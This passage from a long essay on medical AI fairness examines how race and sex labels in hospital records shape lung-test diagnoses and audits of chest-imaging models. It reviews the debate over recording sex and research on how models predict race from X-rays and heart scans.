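A common older rule counts any result below 80% as impaired. Under that rule, the switch changes the first man's result from normal to impaired if he is Black, and the second man's from impaired to normal if he is White, even though neither man's lungs have changed.

James Diao and colleagues (2024) estimated the national effects of switching formulas in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Tests*. The switch could change whether 12.5 million Americans count as having a breathing impairment. Classifications of one broad type of impairment would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. Yearly disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $500 million for White veterans. The old and new formulas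 were about equally good at predicting symptoms and deaths, so the choice between them can't be made on accuracy alone.

A diagnosis of impairment can bring a patient treatment, disability pay or a higher place on a transplant list. But it can also rule someone out of firefighting, or lead a surgeon to decide that a patient with lung cancer has too little lung function for an operation. Critics of the switch worry that Black patients will lose some operations and jobs they would have qualified for under the old formula.

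CT scans provide some evidence that the old formulas hid disease. Gabrielle Liu and colleagues (2022) studied middle-aged Americans whose lung function was normal for their race. Emphysema, a disease that destroys the lung's air sacs, was much more common on the scans of the Black men than on those of the White men. The difference shrank when the researchers used race-neutral formulas.

This can also distort an audit of an AI model. If the "true condition" comes from race-adjusted lung tests, the hospital's race label has influenced the diagnosis before the auditor uses that label to group the patients. A Black man with 3.6 liters and early emphysema could count as healthy, and the audit would then record a false positive for a model that correctly detected the disease on his scan.

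## The argument over sex as a single biological fact

The lung formula that dropped race in 2023 still requires the patient's sex. Most medical researchers regard sex as the simpler category, a biological fact that a hospital can record with one letter. In *Sex trouble* (2022), Kendra Albert, a lawyer, and Maggie Delano, an engineer, argue that medical records rest on three false assumptions about sex. The first is that sex is binary, meaning that everyone is male or female, and a man or a woman. The second is that it is static, meaning that this never changes. The third is that it is concordant with gender, meaning that everyone recorded as female at birth is a woman and everyone recorded as male is a man.

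### Confusion, obsession and slippage

Albert and Delano describe three errors that researchers make because of these assumptions. One of them, "sex confusion", arises because a sex column can hold the sex assigned at birth, the sex on a driver's license or the sex an insurer has on file. Their main example is software that predicts who is at risk of HIV, so that doctors can offer those patients a preventive drug. Almost all the models they examined relied heavily on an M in the sex field. One team reported that its model had found no cases among women. But the team had only the recorded letter and a code for transgender-related diagnoses, so some of the patients the model found may have been women with an M on file.

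"Sex obsession" is the idea that sex assigned at birth is the right variable for almost any question about sex or gender. The US Veterans Health Administration, for example, gave patients flyers that presented birth sex as important for their clinical care and gender identity mainly as a way to help staff address them respectfully. But birth sex is a poor guide to the hormone levels of a transgender man who has taken testosterone for ten years. It can also mislead about patients who are not transgender. As Albert and Delano noted in a preprint of the paper, women are recorded as F both before and after menopause, although their estrogen levels differ.

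"Sex/gender slippage" means using terms for sex and gender interchangeably. In 2017, Walsh and colleagues published a model that predicted suicide attempts from hospital records at Vanderbilt University, and reported that "gender" was an important predictor. Vanderbilt only started collecting gender identity that year, so Albert and Delano infer that the researchers had used the sex field and called it gender. The difference matters because transgender people have a much higher risk of suicide, which a model with only M and F cannot detect.

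Researchers can also shift between biological and social meanings of sex when they explain their results. A Spanish study of COVID-19 patients apparently took sex from the hospital record, then explained differences between men and women partly by estrogen and partly by women's greater share of caregiving. Both explanations could be right, but the recorded sex is not enough to distinguish between them.

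Imaging researchers still use "sex" and "gender" imprecisely. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) use "gender" in the title of *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* but compare patients by "sex" in the text and tables. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) write that a chest radiograph model encodes "biological sex", but the study they cite took its labels from CheXpert, whose sex column probably holds an administrative code. The wording doesn't change the results, but it may lead readers to attribute a "gender" gap to unequal treatment and a "biological sex" gap to anatomy.

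Albert and Delano based their criticism on 28 articles about machine learning with hospital records. Almost all used a male/female variable, and few tested whether the model worked equally well for different groups. They found the articles through Google Scholar and by following references, so the sample can't show how common the errors are in the field. Albert and Delano also don't show that any of the models works worse for transgender patients. They were somewhat reassured by one model, which warns anesthetists of low oxygen during surgery and shows which measurements led to each warning. As far as they could tell, none of the important measurements depended on a sex-based correction.

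### What Albert and Delano recommend

The preprint recommends that researchers document which field they used, how the hospital collected it, what values it allows and whether any of this changed over time. It also recommends that they check the data for errors, work with clinicians and patients, and test models on subgroups without assuming that the groups differ by nature. It says the checks should be strictest for software that acts without a doctor's review.

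Their most ambitious proposal is to replace inferences from sex with direct information. An organ inventory lists which organs a patient has, so software doesn't have to guess from a recorded "F" that someone has a uterus. Hormone levels, laboratory results and genetic data can serve the same purpose. If a dataset lacks these details, researchers could survey a representative sample of the patients.

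The preprint also warns against the common mistake of concluding that an effect differs between women and men because it is statistically significant in only one group. In an invented example, retraining a model lowers the share of pneumonia cases it misses from 25% to 15% among women (200 patients before and 200 others after) and from 25% to 17% among men (150 before and 150 others after). Only the drop among women is significant, but the two drops differ by two percentage points, with a standard error of about six. A researcher would have to test that two-point difference before claiming that retraining helped women more.

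### What "F" stands for on a chest radiograph

Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, offers a way to decide which information to collect. In *Sex Contextualism* (2022), she argues that what counts as sex in a study, and whether sex is relevant at all, depends on the research question. She accepts that sex is real and that comparing males with females is sometimes the right method, but she objects to assuming in advance that it always is.

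One of her examples is a study in which female mice survived infected wounds without treatment. When the researchers repeated the experiment, all the untreated females died. The first group happened to be at the point in their cycle when estrogen peaks, and the second at a point when it is low. Comparing males with females would have given different results depending on the females' estrogen levels, so the study needed at least four groups: females with high estrogen, females with low estrogen, females past reproductive age, and males.

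Richardson compares sex to age, which everyone has but which researchers measure differently for a heart and for a strand of DNA. Albert and Delano write that sex is more like "family history" than like "age". The two comparisons are compatible as claims about sex, because Albert and Delano use age as an example of a simple fact, while Richardson argues that even age isn't simple.

Richardson wrote about laboratory research and explicitly set gender identity aside, so applying her approach to a hospital's sex column extends it. For a chest radiograph, "F" could stand in for at least four things:

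| What "F" may stand in for | Possible effect | More direct measure |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue | Makes the lower lungs look whiter, which can hide disease or resemble it | Outline of the breasts on the image; record of a mastectomy |
| Body size | Smaller heart and lungs on average | Height, weight, width of the chest on the image |
| Hormone effects on bone | Thinner bone after menopause, so more fractures of the spine | Bone density scan; record of menopause or hormone treatment |
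| Referral patterns | X-rays at a different stage of disease or for different reasons | Reason for the X-ray; time since first symptoms |

A woman who has had both breasts removed is labeled F but has little breast tissue, and some men have a good deal of it. An auditor could measure some of these factors in the public datasets. The images show breast outlines and chest width, CheXpert Plus records body mass index, and many radiology reports begin with the reason for the X-ray. Bone density and the time since first symptoms are harder to find.

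Breast tissue is an explanation for gaps between women and men that researchers have tested. The invented miss rates below, for 1,000 women and 1,000 men with the same disease, show how a direct measure would help:

| Label | Little breast tissue | Much breast tissue | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 20% of 200 | 30% of 800 | 28% |
| M | 20% of 900 | 30% of 100 | 21% |

In the audit, the miss rates for F and M differ by seven percentage points, but women and men with similar amounts of breast tissue have the same miss rate. The developer should therefore train the model on more images with overlying breast tissue, including images of men. If the gap had remained between women and men with similar amounts of breast tissue, body size or referral patterns would be more likely causes.

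The sex label would still be useful after the auditor had found the cause. The model misses disease in 28% of the women and 21% of the men, and a hospital should know that women are harmed more. This also bears on sex eliminativism, a more radical philosophical position which holds that science could do without the concept of biological sex. Watkins argues that taking eliminativism seriously puts a burden on anyone who defends a rival account. In this example, the measurements explain the gap better than the label does, but an auditor couldn't tell from them that the model misses disease more often in women.

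### The case for recording sex at birth

The best reply to Albert and Delano is that the letter recorded for sex is usually accurate. The main sex traits agree in more than 99% of people, so an F reliably predicts a patient's anatomy. The letter is also nearly always recorded, whereas Albert and Delano report that gender identity can be missing for more than 75% of patients, even in health systems that lead in collecting it. If staff left a long organ inventory blank, it would be less useful than the single letter.

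Alice Sullivan, a sociologist at University College London, argued for consistent records in *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender* (2025), which the British government commissioned. Her team examined more than 800 datasets, surveys and policies, and concluded that "sex" no longer had a stable meaning in British data. She recommends that questions about sex ask by default about sex at birth, with "female" and "male" as the only answers, and that questions about gender identity be separate.

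The review's count of survey questions supports this. Before 1990, 166 of 168 questionnaires asked about sex and called it "sex". From 2020 onward, only 12 of 70 did. Another 11 asked about sex but called it "gender", and 47 asked about gender identity, 29 of them under the heading "gender". A researcher who combined the "gender" columns from these surveys would mix answers about sex with answers about gender identity.

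Sullivan also objects to questions that combine the two concepts, because of what statisticians call multicollinearity. Suppose 10,000 people answer one question about sex at birth and another that mixes sex with gender identity, and 50 of them give different answers. If each column is half male and half female, the correlation *r* between the columns is 0.99. A regression that includes both estimates the effect of each while holding the other constant, so only those 50 people help to separate the effects. The variance of each estimate grows by a factor of

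1 ÷ (1 − *r*²) = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50,

which makes the margin of error about seven times as wide. Recording sex and transgender identity in separate columns makes the estimate for sex precise again. The estimate for transgender people remains imprecise, because it still depends on 50 people. Most radiograph datasets have only one column for sex or gender, so they avoid this problem but cannot separate the two effects at all.

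Wes Streeting, then Britain's health secretary, also backed the review as important for patient safety, according to the Nottingham Post's *Data on biological sex 'key for patient safety'* (2025). Anthony Finkelstein, a university head who supports it too, warns in Times Higher Education's *City v-c backs Sullivan Review on gender question in research* (2026) that research will be "weaker and less reliable" without biological sex as a basic variable.

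### The Supreme Court ruling

A month after Sullivan's review, the UK Supreme Court ruled on what "sex" means in discrimination law. The question in *For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (2025) was whether the word "woman" in the Equality Act 2010 includes transgender women with a gender recognition certificate, a document that changes a person's legal gender. The judges decided unanimously that it does not, because "sex" in the act means biological sex. A note by barristers, Doughty Street Chambers' *Supreme Court rules on the definition of ‘sex’ under the Equality Act* (2025), reports that the court explained this as a person's sex at birth.

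The judges reasoned mainly from how the act works. They thought its rules on pregnancy make sense only if "woman" has a biological meaning, and that the word should mean the same thing throughout. They also reasoned that if certificates changed a person's sex under the act, transgender people with one would have more rights than those without, and an employer couldn't tell the two groups apart because certificates are private.

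The ruling interprets a statute and doesn't determine what a hospital records in its sex column, but it has affected other hospital policies. NHS England's *Equality and Health Inequalities Impact Assessment (EHIA) template* describes new guidance on hospital accommodation that takes the ruling into account. Transgender people are still protected against discrimination for gender reassignment. A transgender woman can also claim sex discrimination if someone treated her badly because they perceived her as a woman. An auditor looking for that kind of discrimination would need to know how staff perceived each patient, which a record of sex at birth doesn't show.

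### Replies to the review

Jay Todd and Felicity Callard published the first peer-reviewed reply to Sullivan in February 2026. According to the University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations*, they object to a single binary model of sex for all public data and warn that it could damage research and threaten the rights of transgender people. The Lemkin Institute, which campaigns against genocide, quotes their argument that clinical researchers could no longer properly account for people who don't fit the binary.

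This objection is stronger for intersex people than for transgender people. Sullivan wants data on transgender identity as well as sex, so a dataset that followed her advice fully could identify transgender patients. But she advises against asking about intersex conditions outside specialist medical studies, because the question is intrusive and the group is too small to analyze.

Her estimate of that group is 0.018% of births, compared with 1.7% to 4% in Albert and Delano. In a dataset the size of MIMIC-CXR, her figure comes to about 12 people. The estimates differ mostly because they define the group differently. The low figure mainly covers people whose chromosomes and anatomy don't match or whose genitals are ambiguous, while the higher ones include more common variations, such as an extra X chromosome in men. Philosophers also disagree over whether such variations amount to more than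 two sexes. Meynell (2026), in *Are There Two Sexes?*, argues that the idea of "two and only two sexes" in humans is false. In practice, an auditor needs to know whether any of these variations affects a chest radiograph, which an M or F label cannot show.

Critics also question Sullivan's impartiality, because she had advised Sex Matters, a group that campaigns for recognition of biological sex in law and policy. This is a good reason to check how the review chose its examples, but it doesn't affect the argument about multicollinearity.

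The government hasn't formally adopted all of Sullivan's recommendations, and in January 2026 a health minister told Parliament it was still considering them (Merron (2026), in *Data, Statistics and Research on Sex and Gender Independent Review*). But health data standards have already moved closer to what she recommended. PRSB, which writes standards for British care records, has removed the old "Sex" and "Gender" items and made "Sex at birth (observed)" mandatory (*CIS release notes v2.01* (2026)). Gender identity and pronouns are now separate items, and England's old administrative gender remains as a read-only entry.

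According to the notes, the old items were removed after consultation. TransActual, a transgender campaign group, complains in its statement *NHS England is quietly changing how it records patient data* (2026) that nobody consulted the patients affected. The group expects the change to worsen care and points out that many transgender people already avoid doctors because of bad experiences. If more of them stay away, datasets will include fewer transgender patients, even if the sex column becomes more accurate.

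### Which variable should be the default

Sullivan recommends that every database document how it defines and collects sex and whether this has changed, and Albert and Delano recommend almost the same. Both also object to columns that mix up sex and gender identity. They disagree about what software should use when it has no other information about a patient. Sullivan would use sex at birth, while Albert and Delano would avoid a general default and record the trait that matters.

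Cervical screening shows who bears the cost of each choice. Sullivan warns that patients can miss screening if the NHS changes their marker. Albert and Delano begin their paper with a patient whose insurer won't pay for a cervical smear because, according to its records, the patient has no cervix. The table shows whom two simple rules would invite:

| Patient | Has a cervix? | Invited by sex at birth? | Invited by current marker? |
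|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who has had no surgery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Woman whose cervix was removed with her uterus | No | Yes | Yes |
| Transgender man with an M on file, no surgery | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transgender woman with an F on file | No | No | Yes |

Sex at birth is the safer of the two defaults here, because a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary letter. An up-to-date organ inventory would give the right result for all four patients. It would also help many women who are not transgender, since surgery to remove the uterus is common. Staff would have to keep the inventory current.

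Sex at birth can be the worse default for assessing kidney function. The DICOM standard gives the example of a fictional patient, John Smith. Software that used only his sex at birth could report a kidney problem he doesn't have.

In a radiograph audit, the harm is mostly that the model's errors on a small group go unnoticed. A better column would help only a little in existing datasets. If one in 200 of MIMIC-CXR's patients were transgender and a tenth of those had the disease in question, the auditor would have about 33 cases. A measured miss rate of 20% would then have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Sullivan is right that such small numbers limit the analysis, but hospitals could pool their data if they first recorded the information.

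### How sex differs from race

Albert and Delano write that their argument applies "to some extent" to race as well. Both labels combine bodily traits with social treatment, and researchers often use them without asking where they came from. But the traits used to label someone female usually occur together because they share a developmental cause. Midwives in Boston and Alicante would record the same sex for almost any baby, but they might disagree on race because the US categories were drawn up for American purposes.

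Errors in race labels also affect more people than errors in sex labels. Wrong or misleading sex labels mostly affect transgender and intersex patients, who are too few to change the averages for M and F much, though an error can matter a great deal to each of them. Race labels are least reliable for Hispanic and multiracial patients, who are numerous in many American hospitals.

Sex and race work differently in the formulas used to interpret lung tests. Men have larger lungs on average than women of the same height, so a formula without sex would make many healthy women look impaired. When neither option clearly fits a patient, a doctor can ask which part of sex matters for lungs. John Smith's lungs finished growing long before he took testosterone, so the female formula probably suits him, even though the male range suits his creatinine. With the old race-specific formulas, doctors had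 no comparable way to choose for a man with a Black mother and a White father. A doctor could measure the length of his trunk or ask about childhood illness, but those facts would replace the race label, not show which label was correct.

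## Experiments that predict race from medical images

Race labels come from patient registration, and nothing on a chest X-ray obviously corresponds to them. Radiologists have generally assumed that they can't tell a patient's race from a scan. In 2022 Gichoya and colleagues showed that ordinary AI models can predict the recorded label very accurately from the image alone. Such models are also very good at predicting gender and age, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. Race was the bigger surprise because nobody knew what in the image could reveal it. Researchers still disagree about what the models detect.

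Gichoya and colleagues defined race as a "social, political, and legal construct" that depends on both how others see a person and how the person identifies. They describe the hospital labels they used as self-reported, and they recoded these labels as Asian, Black or White before training their models on them.

### What the models could do

The researchers took neural networks pretrained to recognize everyday objects in photographs and trained them to sort chest X-rays into the three groups. They tested each model on new patients from the same hospital and on patients from two other hospitals. The table gives the AUROC for telling Black patients from the rest.

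| Model trained on | Tested in Boston | Tested at Stanford | Tested at Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.983 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| Emory | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.992 |

The lowest AUROC for any racial group on chest X-rays was 0.914, for Asian patients at Emory. Models also predicted race from other types of image, though mostly with lower AUROCs. AUROC was about 0.91 for neck X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms. It was 0.96 for chest CT but fell to 0.87 and 0.90 on scans from other hospitals. For hand X-rays, the article lists 0.91 in one table and 0.87 in another.

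These results are also indirect evidence about the labels. When a prediction is only yes or no, its AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two groups' shares of "yes". In the clinics for smokers that Klinger and colleagues surveyed, 96% of the patients recorded as Black called themselves Black, and so did 10% of the other patients. A model that detected perfectly how those patients describe themselves would therefore score only

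0.5 + (0.96 − 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.93

against the clinics' records. The models in Boston and at Stanford did better, so the labels there are probably more consistent, at least for patients with one of the three labels. This doesn't reveal who chose the label. A clerk who always judged by appearance might produce labels that are just as easy to predict.

### Tests of simple explanations

If a model recognized race only because one group was heavier on average, weight alone should predict race about as well as the image does. Gichoya and colleagues checked several such explanations by predicting race without images. Their preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), also checks whether staff recorded body mass index more often for one group.

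| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index (Stanford) | 0.55 |
| Whether the record contains a body mass index (Stanford) | 0.52 |
| Breast density (Emory mammograms) | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age (Emory mammograms) | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses (Boston) | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together (Emory) | 0.65 |

The image models also kept their accuracy within narrower groups. Among Boston patients whose X-rays had no finding, AUROC was 0.949 for Black patients, and it stayed between 0.92 and 0.99 when the researchers separated patients by body mass index. But a model trained on a dataset with the same mix of diseases in each group reached only 0.75, a drop the article's main text doesn't discuss. Balancing usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set might explain the drop, but disease may also contribute more than it appeared to in the other tests.

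The researchers then removed some of the information from the images. One method treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that carry the overall shapes to fine ones that carry edges and texture. With a low-pass filter, which keeps the broad patterns, accuracy did not clearly fall until the image was a blur. Models trained on images from a high-pass filter, which keeps the fine patterns, still predicted race well when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

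Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels had little effect. AUROC was still above 0.95, and it stayed above chance even at 4 by 4 pixels. Adding noise lowered AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. The model in the noise and blurring tests had trained on clean images, so its performance may have dropped partly because the test images were unlike its training data.

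To find where the signal was, Banerjee and colleagues divided each X-ray into nine squares. Blacking out any one square left the AUROC for White patients against the others at 0.90 or 0.91. They also trained models on a single square:

| Part of the image | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The signal is therefore spread widely but unevenly across the image, and a letter or marker in one corner can't be its only source. Models also predicted race better from images without the lungs than from the lungs alone.

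Bone density was an obvious possible explanation, because Black Americans have denser bones on average. The researchers capped the brightness of every pixel at 60%, which removes differences within the brightest areas, and AUROC for Black patients was still 0.96 in Boston and 0.945 at Stanford. They acknowledge that they couldn't check how much bone remained visible. The capped images may well still show the outline of the ribs, so the test is stronger evidence against bone density as the explanation than against the shape of the skeleton.

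### How a social label can reach the pixels

Social categories can leave physical traces, as in the earlier example of national borders and vaccine scars. Race is difficult to interpret because the label could be linked to the image in several ways, and we would expect different results from each.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | Evidence from Gichoya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
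| Anatomy linked to ancestry, such as bone density or body proportions | Accuracy holds across hospitals and machines, and predictions follow DNA more closely than they follow the label | Accuracy mostly held; no comparison with DNA |
| Living conditions that change the body, such as polluted air or late treatment | Race is easier to predict in older patients | No appreciable difference between age groups |
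| Differences in how staff take the image | Accuracy falls when position, machine and settings are the same for everyone | Little change with a single machine or hospital location |
| Many weak signals together | Removing any one of them makes little difference | Fits most of the removal tests |

None of this evidence is decisive. A model that succeeds at another hospital could still be relying on hospital habits, because American hospitals may share them. If Black patients more often have their X-rays taken in bed, for example, a model could use that difference both in Boston and at Stanford. The age test would miss damage from childhood, because even the youngest adults would already have it.

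Many weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose that the signals are independent and follow bell curves, and that each has the same AUROC on its own. The number needed to reach a target is

n = (z(target) ÷ z(single))²,

where z converts an AUROC into standard deviations of the bell curve. Reaching 0.98 would take about 28 signals with an AUROC of 0.65 each, or about 270 as weak as body mass index. Real signals overlap, so the true numbers would be higher, but an X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels. The low score for age, sex, disease and body build therefore doesn't show that such factors are irrelevant, only that these few cannot account for the result by themselves.

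### Gray levels, position and machines

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, gave models only the number of pixels at each shade of gray in an X-ray, with no information about shapes. On 298,827 images from three academic centers and MIMIC-CXR, the best model separated Black patients from the others with an AUROC of 0.77.

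That figure may be partly an artifact of combining hospitals. The same kind of model reached 0.60 on MIMIC-CXR alone and 0.66 on the other three centers. Black patients account for 18% of the MIMIC-CXR images and 40% of the rest, so knowing an image's source helps predict the patient's race. By the study's counts, 55% of Black patients' images and 28% of other patients' images came from outside MIMIC-CXR. A model that recognized only whether an image came from MIMIC-CXR would score 0.5 + (0.55 − 0.28) ÷ 2, or about 0.63. Hospitals process images differently, which could make the source easy to recognize from gray levels.

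Burns and colleagues also tested complete images from Emory, all taken with the same model of machine. AUROC was 0.99, and it didn't change when they fixed the voltage and limited the exposure. The machine was a mobile unit that staff wheel to a patient's bed, so most of these patients were presumably in a similar position. This is the hardest result to explain by differences in how staff take images.

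*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that William Lotter's 2024 study found technical factors such as the view position to be major contributors to race prediction. In a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands with their chest against the detector and the beam enters from behind. When the patient is in bed, the beam usually enters from the front, which makes the heart look larger. If 60% of one group and 40% of another had bedside X-rays, knowing only whether an X-ray was taken at the bedside would predict the patient's group with an AUROC of 0.60.

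*RadDiff* (2026) compares sets of X-rays by describing their differences in words. The researchers applied it to X-rays of White and Asian patients whose race a classifier had predicted with more than 95% confidence. Most of the differences it described concerned procedure and context instead of anatomy, and the researchers conclude that non-biological factors largely drive race prediction. This conclusion is stronger than the method supports, because the method can describe only differences that have names, and the classifier may rely on others. The high-pass experiment shows that models can predict race from patterns in which radiologists see nothing.

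### Heart scans

Race was much harder to predict from ultrasound videos of the heart. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained a model on videos from 99,909 patients at Stanford and tested it at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. The AUROC was 0.85 for sex but only 0.63 to 0.71 for race. Predicting whether patients were White or non-White from their other illnesses alone gave an AUROC of 0.62.

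The researchers then changed the mix of patients in the training data. With equal shares of men and women in each racial group, the model predicted White race with an AUROC of 0.57. As they raised the share of men among the White patients and the share of women among the others, the AUROC rose to about 0.85, the same as for predicting sex. The model had learned to use sex in place of race. A confounder can therefore produce good race predictions, but sex has little effect at the sex ratios that occur naturally. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5% of the White patients and 54.1% of the Black patients were men, so knowing every patient's sex would give an AUROC of only 0.52 for distinguishing the two groups.

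In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues at King's College London (2024) found a strong signal of race in magnetic resonance images of the heart and located much of it. They used scans of 218 Black and 218 White volunteers, matched by age and sex, from UK Biobank, a British research database. They report accuracy, the share of correct answers, and guessing would give 0.5.

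| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.959 |
| Whole image with the heart blurred | 0.913 |
| Only the outlines of the heart chambers and muscle | 0.742 |
| Image cropped tightly around the heart | 0.554 |

So the model needed little information from the heart to predict race. Heat maps of the areas that most influenced its decisions highlighted the heart in only 6% of the test images. They highlighted other parts of the body, such as fat under the skin, in 42%, and image artifacts in 50%. The body can itself cause these artifacts, for example when fat layers appear as repeated echoes across the image.

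The Black volunteers had a higher average body mass index, 28.6 against 26.9. In *AI can guess racial categories from heart scans* (2025), Tiarna Lee suggests that the model may have detected more fat under the skin, but says the team did not investigate this directly. Oddly, the outlines gave better results than the cropped images, which contain the heart itself. The outlines may have shown where the heart lay in the frame, which cropping hides, or a few hundred people may have been too few for the model to learn subtler differences.

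### Why prediction doesn't make race a biological kind

Accurate prediction doesn't imply systematic anatomical differences between ethnicities, because fat, posture and imaging machines can also make groups predictable. An earlier model that Gichoya and colleagues mention could tell American from Chinese patients by their chest X-rays, and nobody takes this as evidence that nationality is a biological category. Some researchers have nevertheless drawn conclusions about anatomy from the prediction results. For example, a University of Warwick project, which CDAS's *Ethnicity bias in automated chest X-ray classification* (2022) describes, starts from the premise that accurate prediction does imply such differences.

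The experiment also fixes the number of groups in advance. A model trained with three labels scores every patient on those three, including a patient with a Black mother and a White father. Its results can't show whether seven groups, or a continuous scale, would fit the images better. A high AUROC shows that the groups differ on average in some combination of features. Showing that they are natural divisions of humanity would require further evidence that the boundaries are where the labels put them.

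Calling race "social" does not explain how models predict it from medical images. In Stanford HAI's *Hidden Racial Variables?* (2023), James Zou, a Stanford researcher in biomedical data science, calls race "a complex social construct with no biological basis" and says he knows of no evidence that the models detect biological differences between groups. That lack of evidence is weak support for a social explanation, because hardly anyone has run the right test. None of these experiments compared predictions with genetic ancestry, although UK Biobank has its volunteers' DNA. Among people who all call themselves Black, anatomy linked to ancestry would become a more likely explanation if predicted scores rose with African ancestry, and living conditions would become more likely if the scores followed income or neighborhood instead.

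How a developer fixes a model depends on the cause. If the cause is bedside X-rays, the developer can train separately on each position, but if it is body composition, the developer needs images of more body types from every racial group.

### Containing race and using it

Gichoya and colleagues trained models to predict race, whereas hospitals buy models that detect disease. Their experiments therefore don't demonstrate their claim that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. They also note that they established no new disparities.

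Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease, then replaced its last layer with one trained to predict race, keeping the other layers frozen. The new layer predicted race with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.86, so the network's internal features contained information about race. The network may not have used that information to detect disease.

Lee and colleagues found good evidence for this distinction. They trained networks to outline the heart, then tried to predict race from the networks' internal features. Accuracy was about 95% whether the networks had been trained on both racial groups or only one. A network trained on one group can't have learned to tell the two apart, so its features presumably describe the image in enough detail for race to be predicted from them.

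Studies of chest X-rays support the same conclusion. In their summary of work by Ben Glocker's group, including *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Sutariya and Petersen report that race was about as easy to predict from the features of a model trained for a single disease as from those of a network trained on everyday photographs. If the disease model had learned to rely heavily on race, its features should have predicted race better. The differences between racial groups were more pronounced in a larger model trained for general use. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* also found that such a model encodes far more information about race than radiologists can read from the images.

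Training methods also affect the result. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal images, one per patient, and varied them slightly during training by rotating and flipping them (augmentation). With these precautions, race was predictable from their disease model with an AUROC of only 0.64, compared with 0.80 to 0.86 in the earlier test, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the newer test included Hispanic patients as a fourth group. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that augmentation improves fairness and makes race harder to detect.

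### Predicting race on purpose

Zou, Judy Gichoya, Daniel Ho and Ziad Obermeyer discussed the consequences in *Implications of predicting race variables from medical images*, a 2023 article in *Science*. In the Stanford interview, Zou illustrates the risk with a hypothetical case in which one racial group lives mostly near clinics with type A machines, while most of the lung disease in the training data comes from type B machines. A model that learns to associate type B with disease would miss more disease in that group, and doctors may never notice why.

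He also sees uses for predicted race. Many hospitals and datasets have no race labels, so nobody can check whether groups receive equal care. Predicted race could substitute for the missing labels. AI might also describe patients on a continuous scale, which would be more informative than a single "Asian" category for people with Indian and Japanese ancestors.

A model with a high AUROC can still mislabel many patients. If its scores are bell-shaped and its AUROC is 0.98, a threshold that gives both groups equal error rates would classify about 93% of each correctly. In a hospital where 50 of 1,000 patients are Black, the model would correctly label about 46 of them, but it would also label about 70 of the other 950 as Black. Only about four in ten of the patients it labeled Black would be Black. A stricter threshold would raise that share but miss more Black patients.

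Predicted labels also depend on where the training labels came from. A model trained in Boston and applied to PadChest would sort Spanish patients into the racial categories used in Boston, and nobody could check the result because PadChest has no race field. If the model uses the patient's position or the type of X-ray machine to predict race, it will place some patients in a group partly because they were X-rayed at the bedside. An auditor who found more errors in that group might be measuring the effect of the patients' position.

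### Removing race from a model

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that training a model until its features no longer contain information about race is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

Petersen and colleagues start with the strictest version, in which the features have the same distribution in every group. The model's predictions must then also have the same distribution, so it flags the same share of patients in each group. Suppose 30 of 100 patients in one group have a disease and 10 of 100 in another. A model that flags 20 in each must miss at least 10 sick patients in the first group and raise at least 10 false alarms in the second. Petersen and colleagues cite a proof that, for any such model, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in how common the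 disease is, here 20 percentage points. A perfect model would flag 30 and 10, so its predictions would contain information about group membership.

A weaker version requires equal distributions only among patients with the same diagnosis. This allows for different disease rates but ignores differences in severity. If one group's patients tend to arrive with more advanced disease, the model would have to give an advanced case in that group the same score as a milder case in the other to make the distributions match. Two patients with similar images could then get different scores because of their group, which is the unequal treatment the method was supposed to prevent.

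Developers do not need to match features across groups, because they can aim for equal error rates directly. Matching features is also not enough, since features that match in one dataset may not match at another hospital. Petersen and colleagues add that it may even help if a model learns its own continuous version of the relevant traits, because patients of mixed race would no longer have to fit a category, though they call this view highly idealized.

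Removing race from the image is a cruder method, with mixed results. Sutariya and Petersen blacked out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. On the Stanford images, the AUROC for predicting race from the model's features fell from 0.62 to 0.57, but the AUROC for disease also fell, from 0.74 to 0.70, and the average gap between racial groups stayed almost the same. Cropping to a rectangle around the lungs worked better, lowering the AUROC for race to 0.59 with almost no loss for disease. On the Boston images, however, cropping had no effect on race prediction. Cropping to the heart narrowed but did not close the racial gap in how well Lee and colleagues' models outlined the heart. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) extends this method to a version that clinics could use.

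### "The same patient, another race"

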